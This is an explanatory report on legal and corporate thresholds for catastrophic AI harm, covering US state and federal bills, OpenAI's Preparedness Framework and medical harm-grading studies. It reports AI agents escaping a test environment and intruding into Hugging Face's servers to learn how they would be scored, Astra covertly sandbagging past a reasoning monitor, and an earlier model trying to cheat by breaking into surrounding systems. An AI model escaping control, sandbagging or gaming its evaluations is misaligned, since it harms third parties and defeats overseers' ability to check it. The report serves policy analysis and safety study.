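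In US defence engineering, a single death counts as catastrophic. California's threshold is about 50 deaths, and a clear case of Bostrom and Ćirković's global catastrophe would involve about 10 million. Two people can therefore agree that AI might cause a "catastrophe" but mean events of vastly different scale.

The definitions also imply different dollar equivalents for harm to one person. California's SB 53 treats one death or serious injury as equivalent to $20 million in damage. The 2025 RAISE text implied $10 million, and New York doubled this figure when it halved the number of people and kept the dollar threshold the same. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures imply $1 million per death. None of these figures is a careful estimate of the value of a life, and SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death.

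### What happens when a harm crosses the line

A legal line matters because of what it triggers, and the same number can do very different jobs.

In California, the 50-person threshold mainly determines which dangers developers have to plan for and disclose. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of such risks from their own internal use of a model. The law does not let the state stop a model because it is too dangerous.

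The threshold for reporting an incident is lower. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI, lists among the reportable events any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. California has the same threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

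During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. No injuries were reported, so California's reporting trigger for loss of control would not have applied, though a separate trigger covers some kinds of deception by a model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI told the EU's AI regulators about the incident, and contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, says the FRONTIER Act would probably require a federal report of an escape like this within 72 hours, but calls for Congress to define "loss of control" to make that certain.

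Liability has no such minimum. IRMI notes that people cannot sue under the RAISE Act itself, but anyone a company negligently injures can generally sue under ordinary law, regardless of the number of victims.

The most drastic consequence is blocking a model. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had a similar prohibition, but the laws the two states finally adopted do not include one. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and this power is not tied to a number of deaths.

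### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, a proposal to use the 50-person line for blocking models caused an argument. Politico reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had shown members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the line from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use, and the bill would override some state laws.

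Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not step in if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people, or if the danger was AI-powered fraud. The article is right that the government could not block such a model, but it goes too far in saying the government could not "regulate" one, because the draft bill would also require testing, public reports and outside evaluation.

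thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a more detailed criticism from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, who argued that the draft would leave people less protected from catastrophic risks than existing law. On his reading, an imminent risk above the line would not be enough to suspend a model. The head of the agency would also need to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the harm, and the court would give that judgement no deference. The court would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be told to weigh considerations on the other side. Calvin also read the draft as stopping states from enforcing their own laws or court orders to suspend a model.

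His comparison with existing law depends on how much the states can do now. They are at least trying to use these powers. A follow-up post on thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, mentions that eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to bar further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. But their request does not show that a court would grant it.

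Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) was milder. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred some of its rules on auditors to those in the FRONTIER Act, but considered the draft weaker overall, particularly on the power to shut down a model. He also said one reason to weaken that power is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics that the draft had taken its threshold directly from California law. He said the threshold would not free companies from liability or take away the government's other tools for protecting the public. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody can use the power when needed. He conceded that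 it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and said Anthropic would make clearer that states keep a role in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

Cimino is right about where the number came from, but California uses it for a different purpose, which is disclosure. A high threshold there lets developers leave smaller dangers out of their published plans. If the threshold for suspension is also high, the government must leave a model running while it threatens smaller numbers of people, unless some other law applies. Legislators' acceptance of the number for disclosure is therefore a weak argument for using it for suspension.

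### How the FRONTIER Act differs

The FRONTIER Act has the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds but would give the government a much stronger power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use without first asking a judge. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and could last up to 45 days. If time was too short, the Secretary could issue it without notifying the developer in advance. A final order would need a full written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Courts could review the matter only after a final order, except for constitutional claims. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

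The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or approaching, not the disaster itself. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would pose a present risk even if nobody was likely to use the weapon for a year. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI models, reads the bill differently. It welcomed the bill but asked for more power to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If the bill became law, courts might have to decide which reading is correct.

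For the largest developers, the bill adds a test that does not depend on imminence. A licensed outside organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is closer to an ordinary cost-benefit test than to Britain's gross disproportion test. The organisation would also have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, this duty covers only about five companies' models, and nothing obliges the Secretary to act on a referral.

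By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither proposal. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act was still in committee and that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might continue without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, whereas the original would override all state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law. Bills that do not pass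 before the new Congress meets in January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

### Should the line be a number?

The simplest argument for a number is clarity. "Mass casualties" could mean ten deaths or a thousand, and a developer may reasonably wonder what counts as a "significant impact" on a market of 450 million people. A number makes part of the question easier to answer, but the American definitions put one only on severity. They describe likelihood with words such as "foreseeable" and "material", so a developer who thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance of killing 60 people still cannot tell from the text whether that risk counts. The HSE's criterion for major industrial sites sets both a number of deaths and a frequency. Nobody can reliably estimate such frequencies for frontier models, which may be a good reason to leave them out of a law, but a law without them lacks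 much of the clarity that a number is supposed to provide.

A numerical threshold might also restrain the government, which has already restricted access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its newest models on national security grounds. Lawfare reports that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality and withdrew both models for everyone within hours. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Requiring officials to show a danger to more than 50 people would make it harder for them to shut down a model over a minor harm or a political quarrel.

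But this protection depends heavily on how much evidence the government needs. An official abusing the power can claim that a model might kill 51 people as easily as claim it might kill five. Having to publish reasons and defend them in court restrains the official more than the death threshold does. thezvi would instead let the government suspend a dangerous model first and let the company quickly challenge the order in court, because losing control of an advanced AI system might be irreversible.

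Numeric lines are arbitrary at the margin, as are most legal lines, including speed limits. There is no moral difference between a risk to 50 people and one to 51, and California and New York both settled on their numbers after starting from 100. thezvi describes these harm thresholds as a compromise between people who worry about AI and an industry that wanted them higher. LawAI defends a different set of thresholds, those that decide which models a law covers, as useful and necessary even if imperfect. Arbitrariness does more damage when the government's powers all depend on one line, because a small change in an estimate can then decide whether it has full power or none.

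Some grave harms are difficult to measure in deaths or dollars. If an AI system helped a small group take over a government without bloodshed, there would be no deaths to count and perhaps no property damage. An AI system that copied itself onto thousands of computers and could not be removed might do no measurable damage for months. Laws can deal with some of these cases by listing them separately, as the EU does with harms to fundamental rights and critical infrastructure. A few American proposals don't measure harm at all. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under such a ban, the dispute would be over how to measure intelligence instead of how much harm is too much.

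Another worry is that the government would act too late. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by a leading AI company had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. thezvi concludes that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything under these thresholds. That is probably wrong about reporting, since Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. It is also not quite right about suspension, because both proposals consider the harm a model might do. An attack that caused little damage could still be evidence that the same model might soon cause much more.

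If the government did act too late, the reason would usually be that it had to prove that the danger was imminent and that nothing short of a suspension would work, rather than the 50-person threshold. A model that could help to start a pandemic threatens far more than 50 people, so lowering the threshold to five would make no difference in that case. A lower threshold would matter most for moderate harms, such as a cyberattack that might kill a dozen hospital patients.

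The strongest case is therefore for separate thresholds for reporting an incident and suspending a model. A report is a small burden on a company and gives regulators information they cannot get otherwise, so it makes sense to require one even when a model escapes without hurting anyone. Suspending a model can disrupt millions of users, which justifies requiring evidence of a much graver danger, but not near certainty, especially when the harm could not be undone.

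## When do AI developers treat a model as too dangerous?

AI developers mostly judge how dangerous a model is by what it can do. The largest companies have published lists of dangerous abilities and promised stronger safeguards once a model has one of them. For the worst abilities, OpenAI also promises to stop development until it has decided what those safeguards must be. The companies say much less about how much risk they would accept once the safeguards are in place.

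### The Seoul commitments

These lists go back to the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 technology companies made voluntary promises. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", as Raman, Madkour and colleagues recount in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define such thresholds too.

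The wording let companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. Most of the best-known frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

One reason is that nobody has good data on the probabilities. For example, there are no records of anyone starting a pandemic with help from an AI model. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and often span a very broad range. If the estimates run from one in a hundred to one in a million, they can't show whether the risk exceeds a limit of one in 10,000. A company can, however, already test whether its model finds security flaws.

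Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. A capable model behind good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one that anybody can download and alter. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues, who argued that thresholds should mainly concern the likelihood and impact of harm rather than capability.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must not have been possible with the tools of about 2021. Three areas currently qualify, and each has two thresholds.

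| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
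| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, because a model could do harm inside the company. OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

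OpenAI has a second document for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets the harm line at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Although this reduces the number of deaths at least fortyfold, the top two tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks use almost the same words as High and Critical. The size of a harm is evidently only loosely connected to the capability that triggers safeguards.

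Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards, so it is not necessarily too dangerous to release.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, version 3 took effect in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

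### From a harm scenario to a safeguard

To use a capability threshold, a company imagines a severe harm and works out what ability a model would need to cause it. It then tests the model and adds safeguards if it decides the model has that ability. OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, show how this works and where it can go wrong.

Companies can plan only for harms they have thought of, such as a person with basic technical training creating a known biological weapon, and few promise to look for others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers score close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. A company can also decide that a known danger does not qualify. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025, saying the risks did not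 fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this argument unconvincing and pointed out that the framework's previous version had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act. Requiring harm to be immediate or irreversible also tends to exclude slow damage, such as the erosion of democratic norms, which Raman and colleagues want thresholds to cover.

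OpenAI then has to guess what prevents most people from carrying out the scenario. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesises that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially the practical know-how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong. If the real obstacle is something else, such as obtaining materials, a model could do well on every laboratory test without adding much danger. It could also do badly and still give dangerous help that the tests do not measure.

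OpenAI used four tests of laboratory skill. One has 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments. Virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly what the top fifth of experts would reach. Astra scored 55.8%. On another test, about errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41.4%, below the warning level of 54%.

Scores like these can be too low because a model refuses dangerous questions it could have answered. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as successes, which raised the two scores to 63.1% and 45.4%. It also treats every result as a lower bound, since better prompts or tools might improve the same model's performance.

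A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate errors made by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, not that it has done so on its own. But it weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scored poorly on a test of dangerous abilities.

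Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests, though OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology. Such decisions are a matter of judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject, so commercial pressure could affect the result. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say.

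The last step is to add safeguards. For models with High capability in biology, these include training the model to refuse, monitoring users and restricting access. OpenAI promises that the safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not say how small the remaining risk must be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch criticised the framework's sections on safeguards for including almost nothing about the level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". By contrast, each safety integrity level for industrial equipment has a maximum failure rate.

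### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, for its skill at cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI was already under pressure because other models it had developed had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

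Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

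OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally designated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra built a web page that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it. It also combined several flaws to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

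OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, arguing that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Everyone else got a version that refuses such requests and has monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these monitors might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

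Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how the promise is read. Development did not halt completely, because some Astra training and testing continued in August under the new controls. But the promise requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and by 18 August it said it had defined stronger security requirements and begun putting them in place. On that reading, OpenAI can end a halt by writing down a standard, even if nobody has shown that the safeguards work. OpenAI also made the formal designation after restarting the large run, though by then it had been treating Astra as possibly Critical for three weeks.

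OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it, and two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI therefore decided many of the requirements for a Critical model when it already had one.

The evidence for the safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is one layer of protection, and the figure doesn't measure how often an attacker would get past all the layers. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI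 later added to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

Two later decisions show that a Critical rating does not rule out release. In November, OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, which it also rated Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and that the company had sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. In practice, OpenAI treats a model as too dangerous when it lacks confidence in the model's safeguards, and the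 same ability may be acceptable for some customers but not others.

### Measuring risk against other models

Developers often consider a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. If criminals can download a rival's unprotected model that is just as good at cyberattacks, strict limits on OpenAI's model may do little to stop them but greatly hinder the people who fix security flaws. This argument is sensible for any single release.

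Small increases in risk compound over many releases. Suppose that each new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth compared with the models already available. After ten releases, the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start. If companies always compare a new model with the latest ones, the baseline rises with every release, so each decision looks reasonable.

OpenAI avoids part of this problem by measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the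 least careful developer determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Raman and colleagues also favour using comparisons to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one, provided that developers choose an appropriate base case. Their other recommendations would limit the damage from a poorly chosen base case. Developers should leave a margin of safety for errors in their estimates, for example by acting when a model is approaching a dangerous ability. They should also model how likely and how severe each harm is, and set the thresholds together with people outside the industry. Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds now because waiting for better data could mean acting only after a disaster, but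 they don't offer standard severity scales or definitive estimates of likelihood either.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Stelling and colleagues, led by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could raise their scores substantially without new science.

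Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the study's term for the greatest risk a company will accept, expressed as both a probability and a severity. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. OpenAI's figure of "thousands" of deaths gives a rough severity but no probability.

These scores measure companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less in practice. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and his colleagues, so a developer could object that it never agreed to be judged by them. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, some of these documents now have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though a framework is difficult to violate if its promises are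 vague.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, criticise AI thresholds more harshly. They argue that the thresholds weaken established safety standards because AI companies and safety groups have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to society. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths and specifies no frequency, which is very different from aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) express a similar worry more cautiously in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, writing that emerging AI practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. In the standards they review, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risks. An AI company that sets no such limit in advance can choose its safeguards and then call whatever risk remains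 acceptable.

OpenAI answers part of this criticism by saying that it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that other safety measures deal with lesser harms. An aircraft maker that installed an AI model would also still have to meet aviation rules. The criticism is more convincing where no older standard applies, since a company's own thresholds may then be the only ones.

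Developers also reply that nobody can estimate the probabilities yet. This is a fair answer to demands for a precise figure, and false precision can be dangerous, as it was with the Therac-25. But OpenAI says in its legal framework that it already estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, even though its published tiers describe only capabilities.

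The reply also confuses how likely Astra is to contribute to thousands of deaths with how high a likelihood OpenAI would accept. The first is a question of fact, and the honest answer may be a very wide range. The second is a value judgement, which OpenAI could publish without any data. If the company said it would accept a chance of one in 10,000 a year, outsiders could argue that this was too high, ask how confident it was that a model met the limit, and notice if it later changed the number to one in 1,000.

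## How severe have AI failures been so far?

AI failures have killed individual people, but no incident that a leading AI company has disclosed is known to have reached the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that American laws define as catastrophic. Less severe failures are poorly documented. Most studies count a model's errors without measuring how much harm each could do, and many incidents become public only if a journalist or the company reports them.

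An error count gives trivial and dangerous errors the same weight. A chatbot that a dentist consults might invent a citation or a treatment protocol. Each counts as one "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact, but the invented protocol is much more likely to affect the patient. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) use this contrast in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* to explain why they sorted the errors of five language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) by severity.

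### Grading medical advice

Medicine has the most developed methods for this. The most detailed example is NOHARM, a test that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) present in *First, do NOHARM*. They chose 100 cases in ten specialties from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients. They then listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors from a panel of 29 independently rated every action listed for each case.

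The ratings run from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could do severe harm, and a 1 means that carrying it out could. Ratings of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 are uncertain. The definitions of harm come from the World Health Organization. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who has had a serious reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication. Wu and colleagues use Gemini's response as their example of a weaker answer.

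Researchers tested 20 general language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained at least one potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed, and the rest were harmful recommendations. Every model did worse when the doctors' details changed in ways that should not have affected the advice.

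A doctor who did nothing would have made a potentially severe error in 37% of the cases. The worst system made severe errors in only about a third fewer cases than this doctor would have, and the best system in over 90% fewer.

These figures are not injury rates, because no patient received treatment based on the answers. The share of omissions may also be too high, because another language model marked the answers and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide anyway. But Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks like a complete one, so a doctor who trusts the system has no particular reason to look for what is missing.

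Doctors make these errors too. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist doctors two cases each with conventional resources, two with a GPT-5.4 chatbot and two with any tools they liked. The doctors produced better plans when they could use AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good advice the chatbot had given them. A model that makes severe errors might therefore still improve on the care a patient would otherwise get.

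### Harmful advice and missing advice

Other studies find the same tendency towards omission. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions, with higher scores meaning more harm. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the six models scored below 0.5 for harmful advice. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for harmful advice and 1.13 for omission.

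Training models to avoid saying anything dangerous may also teach them to hold back useful advice. The scores only partly fit this explanation. Llama 4 Maverick had the worst omission score, and its 0.60 for harmful advice was one of the two highest, so it was not trading one kind of harm for the other. Opus, an Anthropic model, produced the main scores and was also one of the six models tested.

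*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records written by doctors and by language models for patients with acute poisoning. Records by GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 left out an average of 1.45 and 1.62 items, compared with 0.68 for doctors. The models invented facts about as often as the doctors did. A hospital that checked AI-written records only for false statements would therefore miss most of the difference between them and doctors' records.

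A model that makes fewer errors can still have a higher proportion of harmful ones. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, human evaluators read 50 conversations from each of four models. OpenAI's o3 made 17 errors, of which 11 (65%) were harmful. Mistral Large made 114, of which 37 (32%) were harmful. An error by o3 was about twice as likely to be harmful, but a patient was still better off with o3 because it made fewer than a third as many harmful errors over the same number of conversations.

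Averages can also hide the worst cases. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. That is encouraging, but the average would be low even if one error in a hundred could kill someone. Both models are also several generations old.

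*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who found that models gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 questions of the kind patients ask directly, depending on the model. This range overlaps with NOHARM's, but the two aren't comparable because "unsafe" is a broader category than "severe" and patients ask different questions from doctors.

Having doctors grade every answer is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. *No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of models. NOHARM's automatic grader agreed with doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the grader only identified which actions an answer recommended. Doctors had already decided how harmful each action or omission would be, so the result is weak evidence that a model can judge severity by itself.

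### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is the main public source on harm that has already happened, whereas medical tests measure harm that might happen. The database collects reports from the public and experts, largely news stories. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a scheme for classifying the harms in it. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* explains how to identify and describe a harm, but leaves severity and spread to later versions.

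The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on CSET's work and adds the severity scores it lacked, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), in categories such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss. A language model assigns the scores from incident reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the model's scores match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' scores match each other, though TIME reported that the researchers had yet to fully validate the approach. The model and an expert may still give the same wrong score if a news story exaggerates the damage.

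The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses words instead of scores. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) first separates actual harm from potential harm:

- An AI incident has caused actual harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights.
- A serious AI incident has caused a death or comparably grave harm.
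- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope with its own resources.
- An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident, and a serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Under the OECD's definitions, this was a serious incident but far short of a disaster, while on the US military's severity scale it would count as catastrophic. If the car had stopped just in time, the event would have been a serious hazard in the OECD's terms, which is close to what engineers call a near miss.

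Reported incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. But there is no reliable count of how often people used AI in those years, so the increase may reflect wider use or more press attention rather than more dangerous systems. Only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage.

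Many of the incidents are also not failures in the engineering sense. About half of those reported involve systems that generate images, video or voices, and the share that people caused on purpose has been rising, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. When a criminal clones somebody's voice to defraud their parents, the voice generator works as designed. Over the same period, the share of incidents caused by a system's lack of ability or robustness fell. Such failures may not have become rarer, since a rise in fraud would shrink their share even if their number stayed the same.

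Relying on news reports also skews the record. A fake video of a politician gets plenty of coverage, but a chatbot's failure to recommend a blood test gets none, and the patient may never learn that the omission mattered. The database's editors accept that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), it can concern the cause of an incident, the extent of the harm and its severity.

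### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most closely studied AI failure of 2026 is the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a site where people download AI models and datasets. The models were taking a hacking test as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI asked for an investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI's test would score them.

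According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators.

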